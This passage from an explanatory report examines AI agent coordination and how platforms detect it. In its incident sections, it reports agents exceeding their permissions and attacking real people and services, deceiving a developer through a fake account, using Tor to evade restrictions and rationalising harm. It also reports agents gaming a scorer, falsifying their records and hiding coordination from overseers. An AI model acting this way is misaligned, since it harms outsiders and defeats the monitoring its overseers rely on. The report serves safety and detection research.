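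Posts with an episode received 506% more engagement in their first five days than similar posts without one. They also appeared 243% more often in snapshots of the site's feeds that the researchers took about twice a day. The researchers matched posts on characteristics such as community, time of creation and how active the author was. They tried six versions of the rule, with different numbers of agents and lengths of time, and the increase in engagement ranged from 352% to 506%, with the largest figure coming from their main version.

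Some of this difference is built into the comparison. A post has an episode only if at least five agents comment or vote on it, and those actions presumably count towards its engagement, since the paper doesn't mention excluding them. The average post on the site had 1.8 comments. If each of the 8.8 agents in an average episode left one comment, the post would have about five times the average, even if nobody else commented.

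The comparison is also observational, as Mukherjee and colleagues stress, so it cannot show that the bursts caused the extra attention. An interesting post might attract many agents at once and keep attracting them. The feed could also be the cause, because many agents can easily find a prominent post at the same time.

The researchers also don't know which episodes were manipulation. They labelled activity as suspicious if it came in a burst around content that Moltbook had marked as spam, and nobody checked the labels independently. They describe the labels as weak and warn that ordinary community activity can look the same.

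### Timers and owners

Agents could produce these episodes just by checking the site on a schedule. A timer, or "heartbeat", typically wakes a Moltbook agent and prompts it to see what is new. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), the researchers' agents woke every 20 minutes and followed the same seven steps, starting by replying to comments on their own posts.

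The timers would not have to go off together to produce an episode. Suppose 600 agents check Moltbook every four hours at unrelated times. On average, 25 of them check it in any ten-minute period. If a fifth of those comment on the top post, five agents have commented within ten minutes, which counts as an episode under the rule even if none of them knows the others exist.

Routine instructions could also explain some of the repeated contact between agents. Two agents, moltalphahk and ahmiao, replied directly to each other 260 times during the month. That could indicate a partnership, but it would also happen if both agents had instructions to answer every reply.

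Common ownership may also explain some of the apparent coordination. One X account was linked to 2,328 of the agents in MoltGraph, nearly a fifth of the total, while the next largest owner had four. The account belonged to Moltbook's creator, who according to Mukherjee and colleagues made many agents to maintain and test the site. When the researchers excluded activity linked to the system, the number of coordinated posts in the comparison fell from 5,479 to 2,375, so a large part of the apparent coordination involved accounts with a known connection. The increase in engagement also fell, from 506% to 365%.

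People can also direct their agents in detail. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes files in which owners set out an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, though some owners leave their agents more freedom than others. The study also found people bypassing Moltbook's agent verification to run spam campaigns. A burst of similar posts on the site may therefore be an ordinary human campaign.

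*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) uses timing to separate scheduled posts from those a person prompted. It scores each agent by how much the gaps between its posts vary relative to their average length. Gaps of 230, 240 and 250 minutes score near 0, which suggests a timer, while gaps of 5, 15 and 700 minutes score above 1, which suggests that a person stepped in.

This test may show what triggered a post, but not who chose its purpose. An agent scheduled to run every four hours could be carrying out its owner's spam campaign, while an agent that responds to notifications might post at irregular times without any human involvement.

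### Matching choices without communicating

Agents can make the same choice even if they have different owners and cannot see one another. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions from earlier experiments on people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. For each question, the player chose from a short list, such as five years or five prizes. People who want to match a stranger's choice often look for an option that stands out, which economists call a focal point.

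Each player was told either to pick an option, to guess what another player had picked, or to try to choose the same option as a partner. The researchers scored the results by multiplying the chance that two random players matched by the number of options, so random choices score about 1. If six of ten players choose one of five options and the other four all choose another, 42 of the 90 ordered pairs match, and the score is 5 × 42/90 ≈ 2.3.

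| Players | Simply pick | Guess the other's choice | Try to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, Amsterdam | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Llama models, same questions | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Qwen models, same questions | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| People, Nottingham | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Llama models, same questions | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models, same questions | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

People matched each other's choices only slightly more often than chance when they had no reason to match, and much more often when they tried. The models matched often in both cases. On a question about prizes, people's score rose from 1.46 when they simply picked to 4.33 when they tried to match, mostly because they chose money. The models scored 2.80 when they picked and 2.71 when they tried to match. Matching choices are therefore poor evidence that models intended to match.

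The models did not seem to be matching through reasoning either. OpenAI's open-weight models did not score higher when Aharon and colleagues had them reason for longer. The larger model often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose whichever option came first.

Models from the same family matched more often than a mixture of models, and exact copies have even more in common. A language model gives each possible answer a probability, and copies that receive the same input start with the same probabilities. Suppose a model chooses one hashtag 70% of the time, a second 20% and a third 10%. Two copies will choose the same hashtag with probability

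0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54,

although neither choice affects the other. If the model had no preference, they would match only a third of the time. Different instructions and histories make copies less alike, which may be why the same-model bidders that Xu and colleagues studied had only slightly correlated bids.

Copies that respond to one another can settle on a convention that none of them would have chosen alone. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) repeatedly paired agents running on the same model and had each agent choose one of two words. The agents earned points for matching and remembered their last five encounters. Nobody asked the whole group to agree, but it nearly always settled on one word.

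Larger groups were more predictable. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Groups sometimes went against their agents' initial preference. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", for example, but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". A developer who tests one agent at a time could miss such effects. To study large groups, Flint and colleagues used tables of each model's measured probabilities instead of running the model for every choice, and checked that the two methods gave similar results.

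### Does acting alike count as coordination?

Suppose 200 shoppers each ask their own AI assistant to choose a kettle and post a review of it. The assistants all run on the same model, and 150 choose the same kettle. Any one of those 150 would probably have made the same choice if the other 199 shoppers had never asked. Their choices match because they share a model, so it would be misleading to call this coordination. The agents in Flint and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, changed their choices in response to one another, so they did coordinate, even without a plan.

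A similarity network might still flag the 150 assistants if its baseline came from people, whose choices vary more. Comparing the assistants with unrelated copies of the same model would be fairer, but a platform may not know which model an account uses.

The shoppers have not deceived anyone, so a review site would have no good reason to suspend them. But it could reasonably give their reviews less weight, because 150 copies of one model provide much less independent evidence about a kettle than 150 people do.

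The case would be different if the kettle's manufacturer secretly ran all 200 accounts. It would not have to tell the assistants to work together, or even to favour its product, if it already knew that the model tended to recommend its kettle. An investigator who searched for messages between the accounts would find none, and the reviews might be identical to those of the honest shoppers. Only evidence of who owned the accounts would expose the deception.

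## Have AI agents used fake accounts or hidden channels for goals nobody gave them?

In July 2026, an AI agent invented people to argue with a software developer, and hundreds of other agents organised an attack through a hidden message board. Nobody had told the agents to do these things. Both incidents happened during security tests that the agents were trying to pass, so it is debatable whether they had goals of their own. Unlike a platform dealing with fake accounts, the investigators could see the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions.

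### Two accounts on GitHub

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured how well agents could break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

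In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent wrongly concluded that it could reach the simulated network through a real developer's open-source project, because the developer's email address used a domain that also appeared in the simulated network's records, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The agent then proposed a change containing malicious code to the project on GitHub.

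Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, spotted the code and warned the developer. The agent altered the code, claimed it had left the malicious part in by accident and kept pressing the developer to accept the change. It then used a second account to join the discussion, posing as a user of the software who had reviewed the change and found it helpful. Demir did not realise he was arguing with an AI agent, and he began to doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, and the developer rejected the change.

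Two accounts that exchange a few comments give a similarity network almost no data to compare. Demir caught the agent because he could test what it was offering, but a voter who meets two friendly strangers praising a candidate has no similar way to check them.

GitHub's own defences stopped some of the agent's accounts. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reproduces notes in which the agent recorded that GitHub had instantly suspended its first two accounts. The agent attributed the suspensions to the accounts' disposable email addresses. Its third account survived. GitHub has since suspended the fake personas that Reuters identified, according to Carrier Management (2026).

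AISI discovered this activity on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The agent had been using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff read the agent's records, found the malicious code and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July, and AISI had no system for monitoring the agents as they worked. An agent that connected to GitHub without Tor would not have set off this alert.

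AISI then searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests, containing nearly four million messages, for anything else it had missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In the July runs, it found that one agent had left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts that agent had left behind.

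Several test settings contributed to this behavior. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It did not tell them to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, staff also supplied the instructions for a different, easier test, which led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The agent behaved the same way in some runs with the right instructions, so that mistake is only part of the explanation.

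### Did the agent know its targets were real?

Mythos 5 often wrote that the people it was attacking were characters in the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues, who work at AISI, examined its reasons and found many of them worthless. For example, the developer's project included a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many real programmers use such assistants, but Mythos 5 inferred from the file that the test's designers had planted the developer as a target. It gave this reason in 90% of its answers when the researchers asked whether the developer was real. In 12% of answers, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial.

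The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. Random mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion, so the researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the agent favours whatever conclusion lets it continue the task.

To test this, the researchers took a summary of the agent's work from just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the developer was a real person outside the scope of the exercise. They then either let the agent continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the attack. When asked, Mythos 5 usually answered after about four clarifications that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it was allowed to continue, it carried on with the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers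 also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in only three of 25 runs.

An agent that noticed these runs were simulations might have attacked because it thought nobody would be hurt. That probably does not explain the result for Mythos 5, which considered in only 9% of the runs whether its tools were simulated.

An overseer who checks an agent's reasoning for bad intentions could easily miss this behaviour, because the agent describes its actions as part of a harmless exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues recount that Anthropic found the same bias when it studied four incidents in its own security tests. In one incident, the company's system for reviewing records afterwards would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model had used invalid reasoning to justify its actions. Those actions were more excusable than in the AISI case, since the instructions had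 said that the model was in a simulation without internet access.

Anthropic looked for other cases by first scanning its records for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Internet access was a sensible starting point because its signs do not depend on how an agent explains its actions.

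### Why did newer models attack less?

AISI also built 100 simulated security challenges in which an agent might be tempted to attack an outsider. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it decided not to.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
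| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low rate is not always reassuring. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but mostly because it ran into difficulties or expected them, so a more capable model with the same disposition might succeed. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because, in 89% of its runs, its output stated that its tool results were fabricated.

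Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did much better, but they also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. AISI does not attribute the improvement to better alignment (a closer match between what a model does and what its developers intend), because the newer models may just have been better at recognising the test.

Anthropic also reported an improvement. In its own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The company cautioned that the test does not predict behaviour in the real world. AISI questions whether the models' alignment improved at all.

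In AISI's two experiments, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 almost never delivered an attack in the 100 challenges, but both often continued an attack when the researchers placed them in the middle of the original incident. An agent that takes over another agent's work, as some did on GitHub, may be in much the same position.

### A message board inside OpenAI

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a program using one specified flaw. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but the agents found one another. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened.

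METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through a shared store of software packages, sending more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

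The board began when an agent stuck on a program left a message asking for ideas. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its programs cannot be broken into with the specified flaw, and this was one of them. Within hours, more than 50 agents had joined. They soon worked out how to produce the secret code that proves a break-in, without breaking in. But they believed that a scorer would read the record of their work and reject a code obtained that way, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted their codes straight away.

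The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked. METR had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and most of these agents gave several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
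| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

OpenAI had an early warning on 4 July, when agents' activity overloaded the package store and caused an outage. The agents had been using improvised message boards in training since May. The company investigated, fixed a flaw that had given agents administrator access and switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages. Two days after the switch, agents were leaving messages in the new copy. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, eleven days after the main board's first message, and connected it with the attack the next day.

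The agents rarely seemed to be hiding from people. In at least a fifth of the roughly 1,300 records that METR studied, the agent showed an interest in tampering with its own record, and about 7% of the records contained small falsified parts. In the cases METR saw, the agents said they were trying to fool the scorer. They also tried to get past automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they reasoned about how to avoid human attention. In one of the clearest cases, an agent labelled a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine diagnostics.

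METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some agents still observed limits, unlike the Mythos 5 agent on GitHub. For example, one agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea after another objected that this would be social engineering.

Anyone could post under any name, so the agents had to protect themselves against impersonation. After one agent accidentally posted as another, at least 19 published cryptographic keys so that others could verify their messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

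METR's findings are limited because the records were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of them. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies but was not confident it would have detected them. Skilful tampering with the records would also be hard to detect from the records alone.

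### What a public wiki could show

In a different test, a separate group of OpenAI's agents wrote messages on a public wiki for German-speaking software developers between 24 May and 2 July, while answering research questions under time pressure. The test ended before the July message board began, but it became widely known only in early September, when Reuters reported on it and OpenAI acknowledged it. Volunteers then found more public sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

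Lütje (2026), in *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, reconstructed the episode from the wiki's 14,591 archived edits and the operator's log of page requests. User names were an unreliable measure of the number of runs because one agent could use several. Lütje instead counted the different calendar markers that agents mentioned, since the test had given each run one at random. Some runs would share a marker, just as some people in a crowd share a birthday. A crowd with 230 different birthdays, for example, probably has about 360 people. Lütje estimated that there were 876 runs, and other methods gave between about 800 and 1,400.

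The public traces also made it possible to date the start of the coordination to within fifteen minutes, and they showed that the agents settled on common formats within a day. They also showed that agents could have gained from sharing, because an answer typically appeared on the wiki up to 3.4 hours before a later group reached the same question. Yet Lütje found no reliable link between coordination and progress in 510 groups whose progress he could follow.

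An analysis of the edits alone would have missed much of the activity. The edits contained 3,103 user names, while the request log contained 7,254, and 2,578 of those never saved a page or opened one for editing. Researchers who had only a social platform's public posts would likewise miss members who never post.

Even with the request log, Lütje could not establish who had learned from whom. Among newcomers, 40% of those who used the common marker format had previously requested other pages containing it, compared with 32% of those who did not use it. He first took this as evidence that the format spread from agent to agent, but withdrew the claim because the agents might have behaved alike without learning from each other. He also lacked the agents' instructions and the correct answers, so he could not determine what caused the coordination or whether it improved their results.

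### Forbidden means or a secret aim?

The agents in both July incidents had hidden goals in the broad sense that they concealed an aim from someone. The Mythos 5 agent hid its purpose from the developer, and OpenAI's agents tried to hide their methods from the scorer. But these agents were using forbidden means to complete assigned tasks, so they had no reason to keep deceiving people once the tasks were over. An agent with a lasting secret aim would be more worrying because it would keep pursuing that aim from one task to the next.

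Most of the evidence suggests that the agents were cheating on assigned tasks. AISI concluded that its agent acted to complete the task it had been set. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass their test, and usually explained their plans openly in their reasoning. One of the board's main organisers joined the Hugging Face attack partly to try to reach its own target program, and seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. But its record ended soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

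The agents also helped one another, which is harder to explain as cheating. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances to gather information for the rest. Agents nearing the end of their runs passed on their notes so that a project could continue without the agent that started it. Nobody had asked them to help the group, but the projects were mostly about passing the test. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, so these agents may have carried that habit into a situation where it did not belong.

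One reason to treat the incidents as a warning is that the agents invented people, recruited other agents and falsified records without being instructed to, and an agent with a lasting secret aim would need to do all three. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, argues that failures will have far greater consequences as models become more capable. Mythos 5's excuses are also concerning because they show that an agent's reasoning can look innocent while the agent does harm.

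However, the test conditions were unusual. The developers' filters were off, many tasks were impossible, and the agents had very large budgets. Cheating under these conditions is weak evidence that a model would pursue a secret aim in ordinary use.

Nobody has tested directly for such an aim in these cases. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and OpenAI had withdrawn the main model from use. Earlier checks offer limited reassurance. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, for 24 hours before starting to use it and found no coherent misaligned goals. But the tests missed the model's most concerning behaviour, which appeared only during later internal use, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of the company's assessment.

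The incidents are therefore strong evidence that agents can deceive people and coordinate in secret without being told to, but only weak evidence that any of them has a lasting aim of its own. The developer on GitHub would have faced the same two accounts whether or not the agent had such an aim. To find out, an investigator would have to give the agent a new task and see whether the deception continued, which requires access to the agent.

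## Which detection signals survive capable AI agents?

A platform rarely has access to the agents behind a suspicious group of accounts, so it has to rely on the traces they leave. Capable agents can vary their wording and timing almost effortlessly. It is harder for them to hide that they are all promoting the same message, but genuine supporters also promote the same message as one another. Evidence about devices and money may remain more reliable, though hardly anyone has tested it against AI agents.

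### The AI swarm argument

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that AI agents will get past many of the older detection methods. The article, which 22 researchers published in the journal *Science*, defines a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

- They keep lasting identities and memories.
- They pursue shared goals but vary their tone and content.
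- They adjust as they go to engagement, signals from the platform and people's replies.
- They need very little human supervision.
- They can work on several platforms.

Older operations relied on many accounts repeating the same message until a platform's ranking algorithm promoted it. This repetition also exposed them, because similarity networks pick out accounts that are too alike to be independent. A swarm of AI agents can give each account its own slang, photographs and posting rhythm, so two accounts might support the same candidate without ever sharing a sentence or a link, or being active at the same time.

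Account history is a weaker signal when an agent can maintain a persona for a long time. A month-old account that posts only about one candidate looks suspicious. But an agent with a memory could spend a year discussing football, remember what other fans told it, and mention the candidate once a week. Nearly all of its activity would then resemble that of genuine fans.

The article by Schroeder and colleagues is a forecast and does not test any detectors. They still recommend continuous monitoring for unusual coordination, mainly to make campaigns more expensive and riskier to run. They expect attackers to respond by training swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements.

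Three of the same researchers later worked on *IO Factory*, which argues that the evidence lies in the whole campaign rather than in any single message or account. Investigators would look at how accounts divide roles, how a story moves between sources and how the group reacts to feedback. Some of these signs may become clear only after the campaign is over. The simulator has run with up to 100,000 agents, but its designers have not used it to test a detector either.

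### Text

Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested detectors in October 2026. They collected 1.07 million messages posted between March and August 2025 by 195 public Telegram channels, many of which were covering the wars in Gaza and Iran at the time. They then added campaigns written by Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model. In the standard version, ten fake channels each published ten ordinary posts a day and four that promoted the campaign's claim. The claims were fictional, such as that an invented relief group was diverting aid convoys.

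Depending on the campaign, the fake channels copied one text, reworded it, wrote half their versions in Russian, or restated the claim in the voice of the real channel each was imitating. They posted either within five minutes of one another or over six hours, with or without a shared link. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tried 20 combinations and generated each three times.

Five detectors looked for different kinds of match between channels:

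- Identical text within an hour.
- The same link within an hour.
- Posts in the same two-minute intervals, more often than the channels' activity would explain.
- Similar wording within six hours.
- Similar meaning within six hours, measured by a language model that can match a sentence with its translation.

Each detector adjusted for how much the channels posted, because busy news channels naturally publish many similar posts. It then scored each channel by adding up its five strongest ties. The table shows each detector's AUC; random guessing would score 0.5.

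| Campaign | Identical text | Shared link | Timing | Wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, posted together, with a link | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copied, spread over six hours | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, posted together | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, spread out | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, spread out, with a link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
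| Half in Russian, spread out | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, spread out, only five channels | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, spread out, during the Iran war | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, spread out, vague claim, one campaign post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Own voices, spread out, vague claim, one campaign post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

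The first three detectors worked only when a campaign left the specific trace they were designed to detect. Once the channels reworded their posts, the search for identical text scored below 0.5, so it tended to rank genuine channels as more suspicious than fake ones. Similar wording was a more robust signal, but it weakened when the campaign was small or there was a lot of news.

Comparing posts by meaning identified every campaign that posted its claim four times a day. Quiet campaigns were much harder to find. Their AUC stayed high because the fake channels ranked above most genuine ones, but the genuine channels that most resembled one another ranked higher still. On average, only one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the quiet campaign with reworded posts. For the quiet campaign in which each channel kept its own voice, the rate was about one in thirty.

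An analyst could lower the threshold to catch more of a quiet campaign, but this would also flag more genuine channels. When the detector caught eight of the ten channels that kept their own voices, it also flagged 16.6% of the genuine ones, or about 32 of 195. The error rate varied by political perspective. It was 30% for channels offering alternative views of geopolitics, 27% for those aligned with Iran, 16% for pro-Russian ones, 2% for Palestinian and other Arab ones, and zero for Israeli ones.

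The wording detector had a different bias. During the Iran war, it flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels and 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones. The exact rates are uncertain because some groups were small, including the Israeli group, which had only eight channels. The rates probably differ because some communities relay the same news agencies or echo one another more than others do. A platform that used either detector to suspend channels automatically would silence some political views much more than others.

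These campaigns followed fixed plans and did not react to detection, and the fake channels had only two weeks of history. A real swarm might be harder to find because it could adapt to detection and use channels with longer histories.

Another approach is to look for signs that a machine wrote the text. Detection software failed on fox8, the network of Twitter accounts that posted text written by ChatGPT, although Yang and Menczer found that the accounts' coordination could still expose them. People do no better than the software. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which readers recognised AI text only 50–52% of the time.

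Antonakaki and Ioannidis had more success with a simple classifier trained on posts by one known model. It separated that model's posts from real posts by the same channels with an AUC of 0.96. Part of this separation came from changes in the news, since real posts from an earlier period could also be separated from later ones, with an AUC of 0.66. An unknown model would be harder to recognise, and many honest people now use AI to write their posts.

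### Why every detector failed on the simulated platform

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns inside a simulated version of Telegram. Qwen2.5-72B imitated 100 real channels, using each one's past posts as examples, while the messages from 20 official and state-media channels were real. They designed this as a harder test, because the simulated channels could read and respond to campaign posts.

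No detector worked there. The detector based on similarity of meaning had perfectly identified campaigns with reworded posts in the real data, but its AUC was now about 0.6. To catch 80% of the campaign channels, it had to wrongly flag between 62 and 72 of the 120 genuine ones. The wording detector did about as well, and the other three did no better than guessing.

The main reason was that the simulated channels were so alike that the whole platform already looked coordinated, and a campaign could not stand out. They summarised the same official reports in the same model's style, whereas two real channels covering an air strike might quote different witnesses or disagree about who was responsible. Before any campaign began, the typical simulated channel's similarity score was 6.1, compared with 0.14 in the real data.

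The campaign posts were also more diluted. Each fake channel published about 45 ordinary posts a day instead of ten, so its four campaign posts made up 8% of its output instead of 29%. The experiment cannot show how much of the failure the dilution caused.

The detector raised more false alarms when the campaign succeeded in persuading others. When some simulated channels followed the fake ones, between 10 and 15 genuine channels in each run restated the campaign's claim in their own posts, and the detector then flagged many of them. A real platform would have the same difficulty telling a campaign's members from people who had come to believe its claim.

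Real platforms may become more like the simulation as more people write with AI. They probably won't become as uniform, because people use different models and write about their own experiences. The simulation also exaggerated the channels' shared interests. About half of its messages concerned the wars, compared with about a quarter of the real ones.

### Timing and changes in behaviour

The Telegram test suggests that timing is strong evidence against a careless operator and nearly useless against one that staggers its posts.

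The behaviour-change method of Ariyarathne and colleagues depends less on any one tactic. It compares two stretches of an account's activity and scores the distance between them from 0 (alike) to 1 (nothing in common). Genuine accounts usually scored between 0.1 and 0.3. Some bots scored lower because they repeated a routine, and others scored higher, perhaps because their owners had given them a new purpose.

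The table compares this method's F1 scores with those of three others.

| Signal | fox8 | 32 state-backed campaigns, average |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting the same posts | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Using the same hashtags | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Posting at the same times | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Changes in behaviour | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The near-perfect results on fox8 may be misleading because the human accounts came from datasets compiled years before ChatGPT existed. If their posts are equally old, almost any comparison of timing or reposts would separate them from the fox8 accounts.

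Changes in behaviour gave the best average result on the state-backed campaigns, but the comparison favoured that method. Before judging each account, it learned from labelled accounts in the same campaign, which an investigator facing a new campaign could not do. The test also had equal numbers of coordinated and genuine accounts, so a score of 0.88 means the method misjudged roughly one account in eight. On a platform where one account in 1,000 is coordinated, it would flag more than a hundred genuine accounts for each coordinated one.

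Only fox8 is known to have used a modern language model, so these results are weak evidence about capable agents. The fox8 accounts changed their actions about as often as people did, and differed mainly in how often they changed the kind of content they posted. An agent with a stable persona might not differ from people in this way.

Some bots learn to avoid detection. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, studied 80 such accounts on an experimental social network. Training had rewarded the program controlling them for gaining followers and changing opinions, and penalised it when a detector suspended an account. The program could vary what the accounts posted and when, or activate reserve accounts. Of 225 people who signed up, 86 took an active part over five days and reported accounts they suspected.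 Their reports were poor evidence individually (the average F1 score was about 0.45), but combining them with AI detectors' predictions worked better than using either alone, probably because people and software make different mistakes.

### Connections

Agents that write convincing replies still cannot make real people answer them. In *BotSim*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether connections still reveal bots when their profiles and text do not. They collected 1,907 human accounts from six Reddit news forums and added 1,000 simulated accounts run by GPT-4o mini. The bots' task was to spread disinformation about two wars and American politics while discussing other news. The researchers matched the bots' activity to that of real users and let the model choose which posts to answer.

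The table compares the accuracy of five of the 11 tested detectors on the new bots and on TwiBot-20, an older, human-labelled Twitter dataset.

| What the detector used | TwiBot-20 | AI bots on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Profile and activity data | 85.0% | 75.7% |
| Text | 71.3% | 50.8% |
| Text and profile data | 85.1% | 67.6% |
| Connections, treating all replies alike | 77.2% | 72.7% |
| Connections, separating types of reply | 86.8% | 89.9% |

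The text detector was less accurate than simply labeling every Reddit account human, which would have been right about 66% of the time. Separating comments on posts from replies to other comments gave the best result.

Part of that success was an artefact of how the data were collected. Qiao and colleagues had collected the human activity beforehand, so bots could reply to people but people could never reply to bots. The detectors could learn this one-way pattern, which would be less strict on a real platform. When the researchers reversed some of the links to imitate human replies, accuracy fell at first. They expect people to reply to AI accounts more often as the accounts improve, which would weaken the signal further.

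Connections among the agents may remain useful evidence for longer. The fox8 accounts formed a dense cluster and often replied to or reposted one another. The agents in the simulated election campaign described earlier also mostly reposted one another, but they had no reason to hide. Agents that avoided one another would leave little of this evidence, but they would also lose some mutual promotion.

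Newer detectors combine several signals. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) uses text and behaviour, and outperformed 11 other methods on the fox8 and Reddit data. But high scores on existing datasets may not last. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that many benchmarks are too easy because they compare bots with randomly chosen users. It recommends comparing bots with genuine users who post as often, and testing detectors on a later election than the one they were trained on. Detectors often fail such tests when the bots' personas change.

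### Groups whose members each look harmless

*SwarmReconGuard* (Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya, 2026) tries to detect groups that probe an online service together, using only their requests, and measures what happens when a group changes tactics. It studies a fictional city's online service rather than a social network, but the problem is similar. Suppose 1,000 visitors each look up three ticket numbers. No visitor has done anything unusual, but together they may have learned which of 3,000 tickets exist.

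The experiment used simulated groups of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 visitors, each making three requests. Four kinds of group were harmless, including some that explored the service widely for legitimate reasons. Seven kinds were probing the service, and the detectors had learned from examples of only two of them. The other five used unfamiliar tactics, such as working slowly, mixing in popular requests or hiding among harmless visitors who made up 80% of the group. Repeating each combination of size and kind ten times gave 440 runs and about 3.7 million requests.

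| Method | Familiar tactics caught | Unfamiliar tactics caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with models of normal and harmful activity | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| Fixed formula for signs of systematic searching | 94% | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| Adding up model evidence over time | 75% | 20.5% | 1.25% |
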